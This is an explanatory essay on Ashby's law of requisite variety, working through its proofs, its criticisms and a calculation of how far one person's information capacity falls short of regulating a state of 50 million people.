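# Ashby's law of requisite variety and one person ruling a state through AI

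## What does Ashby's law say?

Under the law of requisite variety, a theorem by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, how steadily a regulator can hold something depends on how many different responses the regulator has. The law applies to thermostats, animals and governments, so it bears on whether one person could regulate a whole state with the help of AI. Ashby used a dictator as one of his examples.

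Ashby (1903–1972) worked as a psychiatrist and pathologist, mostly in British hospitals, from 1930 to 1959, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby*. In his spare time he kept a journal about how a nervous system organises itself, and he became a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The journal shows that he wrote of the need for variety in October 1952 and had a proof of the law by February 1953, according to his daughter Jill in ashby.info's *Biography*. He published the law in 1956 in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, which he hoped would help doctors restore sick people to normal function. The book also influenced Stafford Beer, who built a theory of management and government on the law.

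### Variety

Ashby's basic quantity is variety, the number of distinguishable elements in a set. In his example, the twelve letters c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a have a variety of three, because only three different letters occur. The elements can be anything somebody can tell apart, such as positions of a lever, states of a machine or kinds of trouble in a province.

A system's variety depends on who is observing it. A signaller with two semaphore arms, each with eight positions, can make 64 combinations. A distant observer who cannot tell which arm is which sees "arm A up, arm B down" as the same signal as the reverse, and so can distinguish only 36. A figure for the variety of a state is likewise incomplete unless it specifies the observer. A tax office that sorts incomes into five bands and a village gossip would give very different counts for the same village.

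The counts for independent features multiply, so the total grows fast as features are added. In one of Ashby's exercises, a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart but not their sex, and his wife can tell their sex but not their breed. Together they can sort chicks into 8 × 2 = 16 classes. Because adding is easier than multiplying, Ashby usually took the base-2 logarithm of the count, which is the number of times one has to double 1 to reach it, and gave the result in bits. Eight breeds make 3 bits, two sexes make 1, and the sixteen classes make 4. Counts that are not powers of two give fractions, so a pack of 52 cards has a variety of about 5.7 bits. A set whose elements are all alike has a variety of 1 as a count, or 0 bits.

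Variety is a property of a set of possibilities, not of a single event. Ashby imagined two soldiers, held prisoner by different enemy countries, who each send their wife the message "I am well". One country lets its prisoners say that they are well, slightly ill or seriously ill. The other permits only "I am well". The first soldier's wife learns about his health, but the second soldier's wife learns only that he is alive. A ruler whose governors may report only that all is well learns as little as the second wife.

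### Disturbances, responses and outcomes

In this theory, a regulator is anything, such as a person, organ or device, that chooses responses to disturbances so that outcomes stay acceptable. A disturbance is an event that would push the outcome away from what the regulator's owner wants if nothing responded to it. Ashby gives the example of a water-bath with a thermostat that should keep the water between 36 and 37 °C. Cold draughts, cold water and cold objects dropped into the bath are disturbances.

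Temperature is the bath's essential variable. Essential variables are the few quantities that must stay within limits for the regulator's owner to survive or succeed. In Ashby's example, a mouse that meets a cat still counts as alive if its posture or temperature has changed or it has lost an ear, but not if it is in four pieces. Survival in effect means staying within a set of acceptable states. A ruler's essential variables might be the price of bread and the loyalty of the army.

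Ashby judged a regulator by how much of the effect of disturbances it let through, and the less the better. Suppose a buyer tests two water-baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. One bath's temperature changes with every draught. The buyer chooses the other, because its record is so nearly flat that nobody could work out from it what had happened to the bath. Ashby thought a skilled provider can likewise bring a family through hard times without the family noticing. In a well-regulated state, the price of bread would hardly change even if the harvest failed.

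There are two ways to get that result. A tortoise's shell makes many kinds of bites and blows mostly harmless, without the tortoise having to know anything about them. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and answer each attack with the right parry. Ashby's law is mainly about the fencer's kind of defence, in which the regulator detects each threat and chooses a response to fit it.

He set it out as a game. A table has a row for each disturbance and a column for each response, and the letter in each cell is the outcome of that pair. An opponent, who stands for weather, enemies and accidents, picks a row. The regulator sees which row it is and picks a column. If the letter where they cross is acceptable, the regulator wins. One of the tables that Ashby printed has five disturbances and four responses. Leaving out one response, and labelling the remaining three X, Y and Z, gives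 this:

| Disturbance | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d | a |
| 2 | a | d | d |
| 3 | d | a | a |
| 4 | d | b | b |
| 5 | d | a | d |

Suppose that only a is acceptable. The regulator plays Z against disturbance 1, has to play X against 2 and Y against 5, and can play either Y or Z against 3. But row 4 contains no a, so the regulator fails against disturbance 4 even if it knows what is coming and can choose any of its responses.

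The regulator could win against disturbance 4 if it also had the response missing from this table, which gives a. With all four responses, Ashby's regulator can win every time. The regulator with three responses could also win if its owner accepted b as well as a, since Y and Z both give b against disturbance 4. Ashby's law describes this trade-off between the number of responses a regulator has and the number of outcomes its owner can accept.

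So far the aim has been to keep things as they are, but rulers often want to change them. Ashby dealt with this in a three-by-three table in which every row contains a, b and c, so the regulator can produce any of the three outcomes whatever the opponent plays. If somebody names a target and a perfect regulator works towards it, that person gets the target despite disturbances. Control therefore depends on regulation, and a ruler who wants to change a country needs to be able to absorb its disturbances at least as much as one who wants to keep it as it is.

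### The limit

An arbitrary table supports few interesting general conclusions, because the letters could fall anywhere. In another of Ashby's exercises, a butler expects one of three guests but doesn't know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B, so two drinks are enough for three possible guests. Ashby ruled out such easy cases by considering only tables in which all the entries in a column differ, so that one response never gives the same outcome against two disturbances.

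He proved that in those tables the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. The regulator picks one response to each disturbance, which marks one cell in each row. No letter appears twice in a column, so the marked cells can contain each letter at most once per column. With three columns, a letter can cover at most three rows, so nine rows need at least three letters.

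Suppose a ruler faces eight kinds of trouble and can respond to each by sending either money or troops. The letters stand for the country's condition afterwards.

| Trouble | Send money | Send troops |
|---|---|---|
| Crop failure | a | b |
| Riot | b | a |
| Bank run | c | d |
| Border raid | d | c |
| Strike | e | f |
| Mutiny | f | e |
| Epidemic | g | h |
| Flood | h | g |

If a ruler always sends money, eight troubles lead to eight different conditions, and the trouble alone decides which one the country gets. If the ruler instead sends money for the crop failure, the bank run, the strike and the epidemic, and troops for everything else, only the four conditions a, c, e and g remain. No plan with two responses can leave fewer, because eight divided by two is four. Rearranging the letters would not allow fewer either, as long as all the entries in each column still differ. A third response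 might reduce the number to three, since eight divided by three, rounded up, is three.

A ruler who accepts all four conditions, a, c, e and g, needs only two responses. With those two responses, a ruler who insists on a can have it in only two of the eight troubles, and would need at least eight responses to have it every time. Requisite variety is the least variety of response that keeps every outcome acceptable, so it rises as the ruler accepts fewer outcomes.

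Measured in bits, the division becomes a subtraction. Eight troubles are 3 bits and two responses are 1 bit, which leaves at least 2 bits of outcome, or four outcomes. In general, with V for variety in bits:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

If disturbances have 10 bits of variety and responses have 2, outcomes have at least 8. In counts, 1,024 possible disturbances and 4 possible responses leave at least 256 possible outcomes. Halving the minimum number of outcomes requires doubling the number of responses, so a regulator would need 1,024 responses to hold the outcome to just one. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety".

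The limit is a minimum, and a regulator may well do worse. Ashby illustrated the proof with a table of nine disturbances and three responses, where the minimum is three outcomes, but the letters are arranged so that even the best play leaves five. One row has b in all three columns, so the regulator's choice makes no difference there, and b occurs nowhere else in the table. A ruler could have as many responses as the law requires and still not have the right ones. The game also assumes that the regulator knows which row it is in. If the ruler in the example mistakes the epidemic for a flood and sends troops, the country ends up in condition h, which the plan was supposed to rule out.

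Ashby admitted that in small cases the law is close to common sense. A press photographer whose twenty subjects all need different settings needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby thought the law became useful in very large systems, where intuition fails. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, calls it a very simple theorem with profound consequences.

A controller does not always need at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, although the law is often stated that way. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, points out that this stronger version leaves out buffering, which absorbs disturbances without a response, as a tortoise's shell does. Ashby had allowed for buffering in a more general form of the law. He also proved a version in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that takes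 account of how probable each disturbance is.

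## What does the law forbid, and what does it leave open?

The only limit Ashby's law sets is that a regulator with too few responses cannot reduce the number of outcomes below a certain minimum. The only disturbances that count are those that would push an essential variable past its limits, and one response can work against many of them. Many writers state a much stronger law. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), for example, requires a controller to "contain as much variety as the phenomenon it attempts to control", so a phenomenon with ten states needs a controller with an answer to each of the ten. Under that version, one person could not rule a country, since a country of millions has more states than any person.

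### Which disturbances count

Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, imagines a thermostat with a pointer that moves along a scale from 0 to 100 °C. The thermostat can only switch the heater on or off, so only two states of the room matter to it, "too cold" and "warm enough", whether the scale is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It doesn't need separate responses to a draught, an open door and a snowstorm, because the response to all of them is more heat.

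To find the requisite variety, one can list, for each disturbance, every response that would leave an acceptable outcome, and then look for the smallest set of responses that includes at least one from every list. Suppose a ruler faces four kinds of trouble:

| Trouble | Responses that would work |
|---|---|
| Riot | police, talks |
| Strike | talks, money |
| Crop failure | money, grain |
| Flood | money, troops |

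The table contains five different responses, but money and talks are enough for all four troubles, so the requisite variety is two. If the ruler runs out of money, the requisite variety rises to three, because handling the same four troubles then takes talks, grain and troops.

Ryan (2008), in *What is a Systems Approach?*, makes this way of counting part of the law itself, so that disturbances count as one if the same response can counter them. Ryan adds that the law depends heavily on this counting and applies to real cases only if somebody has done it. The law then comes close to a truism, since a regulator needs as many responses as there are kinds of disturbance that need different responses. The hard part is finding out how many kinds there are, and patterns among the disturbances can make the number smaller than it looks.

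The law sets only a minimum for the variety of a regulator's responses, so it doesn't settle whether a regulator should have more. Heylighen and Joslyn, on Principia Cybernetica Web, recommend having as many responses as possible, because there is no limit to the disturbances a system might meet. Berrisford disagrees. He imagines a government that records every citizen as rich or poor and as communist or capitalist, although its only aim is to tell rich communists to give away their money or change their politics. It tracks four kinds of citizen but needs only two, rich communists and everybody else. Berrisford's advice makes sense for disturbances that a government already knows about, and Heylighen and Joslyn's for the ones it hasn't thought of.

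### Buffering

Ashby represented buffering, such as the tortoise's shell provides, by repeating letters within a column. In the five-row table of the previous section, a regulator that always plays X gets b, a, d, d and d. The five disturbances produce only three outcomes, even though the regulator never changes its move.

If each letter in a column occurs k times, the minimum number of outcomes falls to a k-th of what it was. In bits, with K for the base-2 logarithm of k:

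V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses) − K

In the earlier example, a ruler with two responses to eight troubles could not reduce the country's possible conditions below four. Suppose granaries and dykes now make the troubles alike in pairs, so that a given response leads to the same condition for both troubles in a pair. This 1 bit of buffering lowers the minimum to two conditions, although the ruler has no new responses or information.

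Heylighen and Joslyn give the example of a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poison. It has only two actions, making more random movements or fewer, but it copes with many kinds of danger and opportunity because random movement is normally enough to bring it somewhere better. Without K, the law would wrongly imply that the bacterium cannot do this.

### The law with probabilities

Ashby also stated the law in terms of entropy, a measure that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had introduced into the study of communication. Entropy takes into account how likely each event is, whereas a plain count gives a flood that comes once in a century the same weight as a strike that comes every year. If the possible events have probabilities p, the entropy H is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all events. Eight equally likely troubles have an entropy of 3 bits, the same as their variety.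 If crop failure accounts for half of all cases and the other seven troubles share the rest equally, the entropy is only about 2.4 bits, because a ruler who always expects a crop failure is right half the time.

Let D be the disturbance, R the regulator's response and E the outcome. H(R given D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once the disturbance is known, and H(D given R) is the uncertainty about the disturbance once the response is known. The proof takes four steps.

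1. The uncertainty about D and R together is the same whichever of them an observer learns first:
 H(D) + H(R given D) = H(R) + H(D given R)
2. Assume, as in the table game, that one response never gives the same outcome against two disturbances. Anybody who knows the response and the outcome can then work out the disturbance. So for somebody who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance:
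 H(D given R) ≤ H(E given R)
3. Learning the response cannot, on average, make an observer less certain of the outcome:
 H(E given R) ≤ H(E)
4. H(D given R) is therefore at most H(E). Putting H(E) in its place in step 1 gives H(D) + H(R given D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), or:
 H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R given D) − H(R)

If the regulator always answers the same disturbance in the same way, H(R given D) is zero and the minimum is H(D) − H(R), which matches the subtraction for plain counts. If the regulator is partly random, the minimum is higher, because responses help only to the extent that they depend on the disturbance. Suppose the ruler in the earlier example, who could send either money or troops against eight equally likely troubles, tosses a coin each time. The responses have 1 bit of entropy, but all of it comes from the coin, so H(R given D) is also 1 bit. The two cancel, and the minimum stays at 3 bits.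 In that table, the coin leaves all eight conditions equally likely, which is no better than sending money every time.

For this reason *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) treats H(R given D) as a lack of "requisite knowledge", meaning that the regulator doesn't know which response fits. The same paper subtracts a term for buffering as well, which gives the fullest form of the law:

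H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R given D) − H(R) − K

In the simple version of the law, the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. Ryan mistakenly prints "at most", which would turn this minimum into a guarantee that any ruler with enough responses would succeed, even one who chose them at random.

### Shannon's theorem 10

Shannon's tenth theorem concerns a message that picks up noise on its way, and a second channel that carries corrections to the receiver. Shannon proved that the corrections can remove no more noise than the second channel's capacity allows. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby matched noise to disturbance, the correction channel to the regulator, and the message to an outcome that never changes and so has zero entropy. A regulator can therefore regulate no more than its capacity as a channel allows. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*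 (2015) describes Ashby's law as a generalisation of Shannon's theorem, while Ryan calls it a restatement.

Channel capacity is the maximum rate at which a person, office or machine can take in information and pass it on as responses. It brings time into the law, because a regulator that can choose only one response a week gains little from having a long list of them.

Ashby described a ship whose bridge can order one of nine engine speeds at most every five seconds and turn the wheel to one of fifty positions every second. The engine orders carry about 0.6 bits a second and the wheel about 5.6. Since experience shows that these controls are normally enough, Ashby asked his readers to estimate the most disturbance that gusts, traffic and shoals can normally bring, which is a little over 6 bits a second. In another exercise, an insect's optic nerve has a hundred fibres that carry 20 bits a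 second each, and ten separate dangers may each be present or absent in any second. The nerve can carry 2,000 bits a second, far more than the 10 needed to report the dangers, but the insect may still die if its legs are too slow.

### Regulating by error

In the table game, the regulator has information about the disturbance before it responds. Many real regulators get that information only from the harm the disturbance does, which Ashby called regulation by error. A water bath's thermostat, for example, can't respond to a cold flask until the water has begun to cool. Similarly, people who move to high altitude develop more red blood cells only after their tissues have been short of oxygen for some time.

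A regulator that responds only to the outcome can't hold it perfectly constant. If two different disturbances led to the same outcome, the regulator would have made the same response to both. But in the tables that the law covers, one response never gives the same outcome against two disturbances. There are therefore as many outcomes as disturbances, and the regulator has achieved nothing. Ashby also argued, more intuitively, that the regulator gets its information through the variable it is trying to keep constant, so the better it regulates, the less information it gets.

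Thermostats still work, because a water-bath cools gradually, and a drop of a fraction of a degree is enough to switch on the heater before a large error develops. If the owner accepts anything between 36 and 37 °C, the errors that switch on the heater can all stay within that range. Regulation by error therefore suits variables that change gradually, and works badly for sudden events such as a coup.

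The alternative is to respond to the cause. Ashby and Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, gave the example of a cow in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if somebody blows ice-cold air past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because the skin has already sensed the cold. The brain centre is only a reserve. A ruler who learns of a bad harvest from the price of bread is responding to the effect, like the water-bath. If inspectors report on the fields in June, the ruler can buy grain before the price moves.

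### Does a regulator need a model?

Conant and Ashby called a regulator good if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. They proved that the simplest good regulator always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. They described this as a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's responses, and took it to mean that the regulator is a model of the system.

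To prove this, suppose that, in one state of the system, the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome a and sometimes one that leads to outcome b, and that a is the more common outcome overall. Always choosing the response that leads to a would make the probabilities of a and b more unequal, which lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't the best one. The best regulator may still vary its response to a given state, but only among responses that lead to the same outcome. This variation achieves nothing, so the simplest such regulator always responds to a given state in the same way.

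The theorem has several assumptions:

- The regulator knows exactly which state the system is in.
- The state and the response together determine the outcome, with no further element of chance.
- The probabilities of the system's states stay the same. Conant and Ashby thought that they could change slowly, as long as the regulator's rule changed with them.
- A good regulator makes outcomes predictable, whether or not anybody likes them.

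The last assumption has odd results. The LessWrong post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* repeats an example by Daniel Scholten, in which a thermostat that reliably heats a living room to 350 °F, as hot as an oven, counts as a good regulator. A ruler who kept the price of bread constant at ten times what people could pay would also count as one.

Conant and Ashby concluded from this that anyone who wants to regulate a complex system must model it, and that the brain must model its environment. They admitted in the same paper that some of the best regulators are not models, though they called these all "unnecessarily complex".

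Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that this admission contradicts the title, since the proof covers only some good regulators and the title claims all of them. John Wentworth, who later proved stronger versions of the theorem, objected to the word "model". A reader's comment under the LessWrong post cites his view that he may never have come across a maths paper with a more misleading title and summary. Most people would expect a model of a country to represent its parts and how they affect one another, but the theorem only requires a rule that gives a response for each state. The ruler's best plan for the eight troubles in the earlier example is just a list with eight entries, yet it is a model of the country in Conant and Ashby's sense.

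A reader objects in another comment under the post that real thermostats fall outside the theorem because they measure the outcome, not the state of the system. Conant and Ashby believed their result covered regulation by error too, and the post's author suggests treating a thermostat as a chain of single steps. The commenters did not agree on whether that is legitimate.

Control theorists have a stronger result, the internal model principle. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller must contain an internal model to regulate perfectly against a whole class of inputs. Virgo and colleagues think that attempts to generalise Conant and Ashby's theorem often rely on assumptions too strong to be widely useful, so they offer a replacement. They call a regulator good if it and its surroundings can start in some acceptable condition and stay within acceptable conditions for ever.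 They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates as it receives new sensory information. But these beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation, and they can be trivial. For example, a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens would be interpreted as always believing the same thing.

Some papers still cite the theorem as if it proved what its title claims. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for example, accepts that regulation requires an internal model and denies only that having one makes a thing conscious. But a ruler needs only to tell apart the situations that call for different responses and to know which response goes with each. If there are eight situations, a list will do. If there are millions, nobody can write the list, and the ruler needs a way to work out the response from the facts,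 which is much closer to a model in the ordinary sense.

### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argued that Ashby's idea is "not a generally applicable law but a limited tautology". He thought that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore many phenomena that contradict it and may overlook good ways to design a controller. He accepted that it offers one strategy among others in certain situations.

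Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", because it is about how letters can be arranged in a table. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. No experiment can refute it, and nobody can get round it by inventing a better machine. A law that is true by logic can still be useful. Arithmetic is also true by logic, and a ruler can use it to find out that the treasury won't cover the army's wages.

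Ashby's first proof assumes that no letter occurs twice in a column, meaning that two disturbances met with the same response never have the same outcome. This is often false in practice. Adding a term K for buffering corrects the formula, but it also lets the law's defenders explain any result. If a regulator with few responses does well, they can claim that there was a lot of buffering, and if one with many responses does badly, they can claim that it had the wrong ones. The law excludes something only if somebody has estimated the disturbances, the responses and the buffering separately, without inferring any of them from the result. Ashby's ship example fails this test, because he worked out the size of the disturbances from the fact that the ship was under control.

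Dewhurst's worry about design is a fair criticism of the popular version of the law, that a controller must match the variety of what it controls. Someone who believes this will keep adding responses, even where a thicker wall or a bigger granary would do the job more cheaply.

### Who counts the states?

Berrisford mainly objects to applying the law to whole societies, which he considers more art than science. Variety depends on which variables an observer chooses, and a large organisation has thousands of them, so he thinks its variety is impossible to calculate. In his example, a nation whose one citizen is either rich or poor and either communist or capitalist has a variety of four. He thinks Ashby's measure gives no answer for a nation of a million citizens.

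A nation's variety depends on what its government is trying to track. Suppose a nation has a million citizens, each either rich or not and either communist or not. If it matters which citizens are in which of the four groups, the variety is 2 bits per citizen, or 2 million bits in all. If only the size of each group matters, the variety is about 57 bits. If the government only wants to know how many rich communists there are, the variety is about 20 bits, and if it only wants to know whether there are any, the variety is 1 bit. So anybody who claims that a country has more variety than one person can handle has to specify which variables the person is trying to control, and few people who apply the law to societies do so.

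But a ruler's aims do pick out some variables, and an inequality can be useful without exact numbers if its two sides are far enough apart. For example, one clerk clearly can't answer a million letters a day, even if we don't know exactly how many the clerk can answer. The objection is strongest when the two sides are close or nobody has stated the aims.

Berrisford also points out that several controllers often act on the same thing, as parents and teachers do on a child, and that they may want different results. Markets, courts and foreign governments all affect the price of bread. Ashby's scheme can include them, because a disturbance may have many parts. Ashby mentions a cyclist who has to deal with traffic and gusts of wind at once, and treats each combination as a single disturbance. For the ruler, the other controllers either add to the disturbances or absorb some of them. The theorem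 still holds, but variety is harder to count, since bits from independent sources add up and people, unlike gusts, may change their behavior in response to the ruler.

### What a regulator needs besides variety

Requisite variety is necessary for regulation but not sufficient. The regulator also needs the right responses, the knowledge of when to use them and the time to act. The responses must be strong enough too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of a heating system that lacks requisite variety because it is too weak to keep a room warm in a blizzard, even if it works well on an ordinary winter day. The paper counts only what a system will do towards its variety, not everything it can do. If an army would refuse to fire on a crowd, the ruler does not have that response, even if the general staff has planned for it.

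Responses must also match the scale of the disturbance. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) criticises Ashby's law for ignoring scale. The body, for example, meets infection with skin that keeps most things out, clotting that deals with any wound, and immune cells that recognise one particular germ. *Special Operations Forces* (2016) argues that the law alone can't explain how an organism copes with threats of several sizes at once. A thousand village constables acting separately have a large variety of responses between them, and could settle a thousand different quarrels in one afternoon. They could not stop an invasion unless somebody got them to act together, and meanwhile they would have far fewer responses to quarrels.

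## How far does one person fall short of the variety of a state?

A country is a very large system, but in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* Ashby attributed the difficulty of regulating large systems to the variety of the disturbances rather than to size. Size and variety usually go together, because each part of a system may start in a state the regulator doesn't know and may let in disturbances from outside. But a large system can have less variety than a small one. A warehouse of a million identical crates is easier to keep in order than a cabinet of ten feuding ministers.

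### Fixed capacity

A regulator can do no more than its channel capacity allows, so rearranging its insides won't help if that capacity is fixed. Ashby compared this limit to a discovery by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Fisher showed that there is a maximum amount of information a statistician can get from a given set of data, where people had assumed that a cleverer statistician could always get more. Shannon later showed that communication channels have a maximum too. A regulator at its maximum can only choose which things to control and which to neglect. Ashby's example is an ecologist who may decide to control viruses and leave bacteria alone but can't do everything. Likewise, a ruler who spends the whole day on the army has no capacity left for the harvest.

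Ashby applied the law to Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly described as total. Ashby thought that Hitler, as a regulator, had "just 1 man-power, and no more". He admitted that the future would have to test this claim, and said its chief virtue was that it was exact. The claim is less exact than it sounds, because he didn't say there how many bits make up one man-power.

The claim also covers only the dictator's own choices. In a 1958 paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby pointed out that "the capacity of Man" could mean the capacity of one person, a team or a whole society. A team can raise its limit by recruiting, but a whole society has nobody left to recruit. A dictatorship is a team, so when the tax office deals with a problem that the dictator never hears about, that adds to the regime's regulation but not to the dictator's.

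In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces at least a million bits of variety a day. Ten signallers, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter, bring him 576,000 bits of intelligence. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits. Both totals are below a million, so he cannot achieve complete regulation. More signallers would tell him more about what was happening, but he could still dictate only 360,000 bits of orders.

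### How much can one person handle?

Psychologists began to measure people as information channels soon after Shannon published his theory. In 1952 Hick found that the time people take to choose grows with the logarithm of the number of options, according to *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*. Going from two options to four therefore adds as much time as going from four to eight. Each extra bit takes about the same time, so it makes sense to measure a person's rate of choosing in bits per second.

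Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, have since compared results from many such tasks. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, hits ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit. They didn't count how hard the typist hits the keys, because that doesn't change the text. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes this rate as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. A regulator needs this kind of capacity.

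Meister argues in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'* that the typist's fingers do not set the limit, because people take in information at about the same rate as they act on it. The evidence includes a competitor who studied a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or about 12 a second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and one who memorised binary digits for five minutes took in about 5.

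Some of the rates that Zheng and Meister list are higher, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. But *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites 39 bits a second for the sounds of speech and only about 13 for the words, which are what a ruler listening to a minister needs. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated that deliberate control of attention and choice runs at only 3 to 4 bits a second. They varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it, and calculated the rate from people's accuracy.

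Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate of 10 bits leaves out the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times (2024), although he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". He and Pruszynski later made the same objection in a published comment, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), which uses the figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice. A ruler governs by reading, talking and choosing, so the objection makes little difference here.

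A ruler also can't overcome the limit by thinking about several things at once. Zheng and Meister argue that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, and a guest at a noisy party follows one conversation, although their ears pick up all of them. A ruler listening to ten ministers talking at once will understand about one of them.

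Ashby's figures come from an exercise about reading. He took printed English to have about 10 bits a word and readers to manage about 200 words a minute, which makes about 33 bits a second. This is more than three times Zheng and Meister's general figure, partly because their estimate of 1 bit a letter gives only about 5 bits a word. Ashby also meant the exercise as a lower bound on the capacity of the optic nerve, not as an estimate of how fast people make decisions, and reading reports is only part of a regulator's work.

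In a ten-hour working day, a ruler could handle 360,000 bits at Zheng and Meister's rate, 1.2 million at Ashby's, and only 108,000 to 144,000 at the rate Wu and colleagues found. Even 360,000 is probably too high, because it is based on several records that champions set in a few seconds or minutes, and nobody can keep up that pace for ten hours.

### A sum for 50 million people

Suppose a state has 50 million people, and each of them has one matter a day that is as likely as not to need the ruler's attention. Each matter then has 1 bit of entropy, and if the matters are independent, they total 50 million bits a day. That is about 139 times what the ruler can handle at Zheng and Meister's rate and 42 times at Ashby's. By this reckoning, one person cannot come close to regulating the state.

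But most things that could go wrong on a given day don't. If each matter goes wrong only once in a thousand days, its entropy is

0.001 × log₂(1,000) + 0.999 × log₂(1,000/999) ≈ 0.0114 bits

and 50 million such matters have about 570,000 bits. That is 1.6 times the ruler's daily capacity at Zheng and Meister's rate, and about half of it at Ashby's. The table shows how long the ruler would need at each rate to take in one day's matters.

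| Chance that a matter goes wrong | Cases a day | Total bits | Time at 10 bits a second | Time at 33 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 25 million | 50 million | 1,389 hours | 417 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 500,000 | 4 million | 112 hours | 34 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 570,000 | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 50 | 1,070 | 2 minutes | half a minute |

The population is the same in every row, yet the ruler's task takes anywhere from two minutes to almost two months, so whoever chooses the chance can get nearly any answer. The number of matters per person is equally open to choice. If everybody had ten independent matters a day, such as their health, job and debts, all the totals would be ten times larger.

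The totals also depend on how well the reports are coded. Ashby described a code of Shannon's for a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D, with A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth each. The code gives A one binary digit, B two, and C and D three each, so common letters take up less room. A message that would have needed eight symbols then fits into seven. The ruler's officials could likewise shorten their reports by listing only the people in trouble.

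Even so, with a chance of one in a thousand the list would have 50,000 names. If each name were two words long, reading the list at 200 words a minute would take more than eight hours, with less than a second for each case. At the end the ruler would know who was in trouble but not what the trouble was. If there were eight equally likely kinds of trouble, reporting the kind would add 3 bits a case and raise the total from 570,000 bits to 720,000. It's hard to imagine anyone governing like that, even though 570,000 bits is low enough to make personal rule look almost possible.

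So far the sum has treated each person's matters as unrelated to everybody else's, which is the worst case. For any set of matters X₁ to Xₙ,

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ)

and the two sides are equal only if the matters are independent. Ashby showed this with traffic lights. Three lamps that can each be on or off could make eight combinations, or 3 bits, but British traffic lights use only four combinations, or 2 bits. If a clock runs them through the same cycle all day, the whole day's sequence has only 2 bits, because anybody who knows where it started knows the rest.

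People's troubles also depend on one another. If the 50 million people lived in 50,000 villages of 1,000 people, and everybody in a village always had the same fate, a matter with even odds would have only 50,000 bits across the country. The ruler could take that in within an hour and a half at 10 bits a second.

Real dependence is looser. If the whole population stood in a line and each person's fate matched the previous person's nine times out of ten, each fate would add about 0.47 bits once the previous one was known. The total would fall only from 50 million bits to about 23 million. If the fates matched 99 times out of 100, it would fall to about 4 million. For it to fall to 360,000, neighbours' fates could differ only about once in 1,700 pairs. Dependence between people always lowers the total, but it has to be very strong before one person can follow a matter with even odds.

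Dependence between disturbances doesn't make them smaller. A drought that hits every village at once takes 1 bit to report, but the ruler still has to find grain for the whole country.

The same numbers show roughly how far apart Ashby's three limits are. In the case with even odds, one person handling every matter falls short by a factor of 139. A team of 139 people would have just enough capacity, as long as they could divide the matters without having to consult one another. If all 50 million people worked at the same rate, each handling only their own matter, their combined capacity would be 18 trillion bits a day, 360,000 times what the task requires.

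### What the sum leaves out

This calculation assumes that every report is correct. Ashby repeats an example of Shannon's in which equal numbers of 0s and 1s go down a line and one in a hundred arrives wrong. About 8% of the information is lost, rather than 1%, because the receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong. Errors matter more when the trouble being reported is rare. If one person in a thousand is in trouble and one report in a hundred is wrong, about 500,000 people will be wrongly reported as in trouble, ten for every real case. The ruler would then have to take in about 4.4 million bits of reports a day instead of 570,000.

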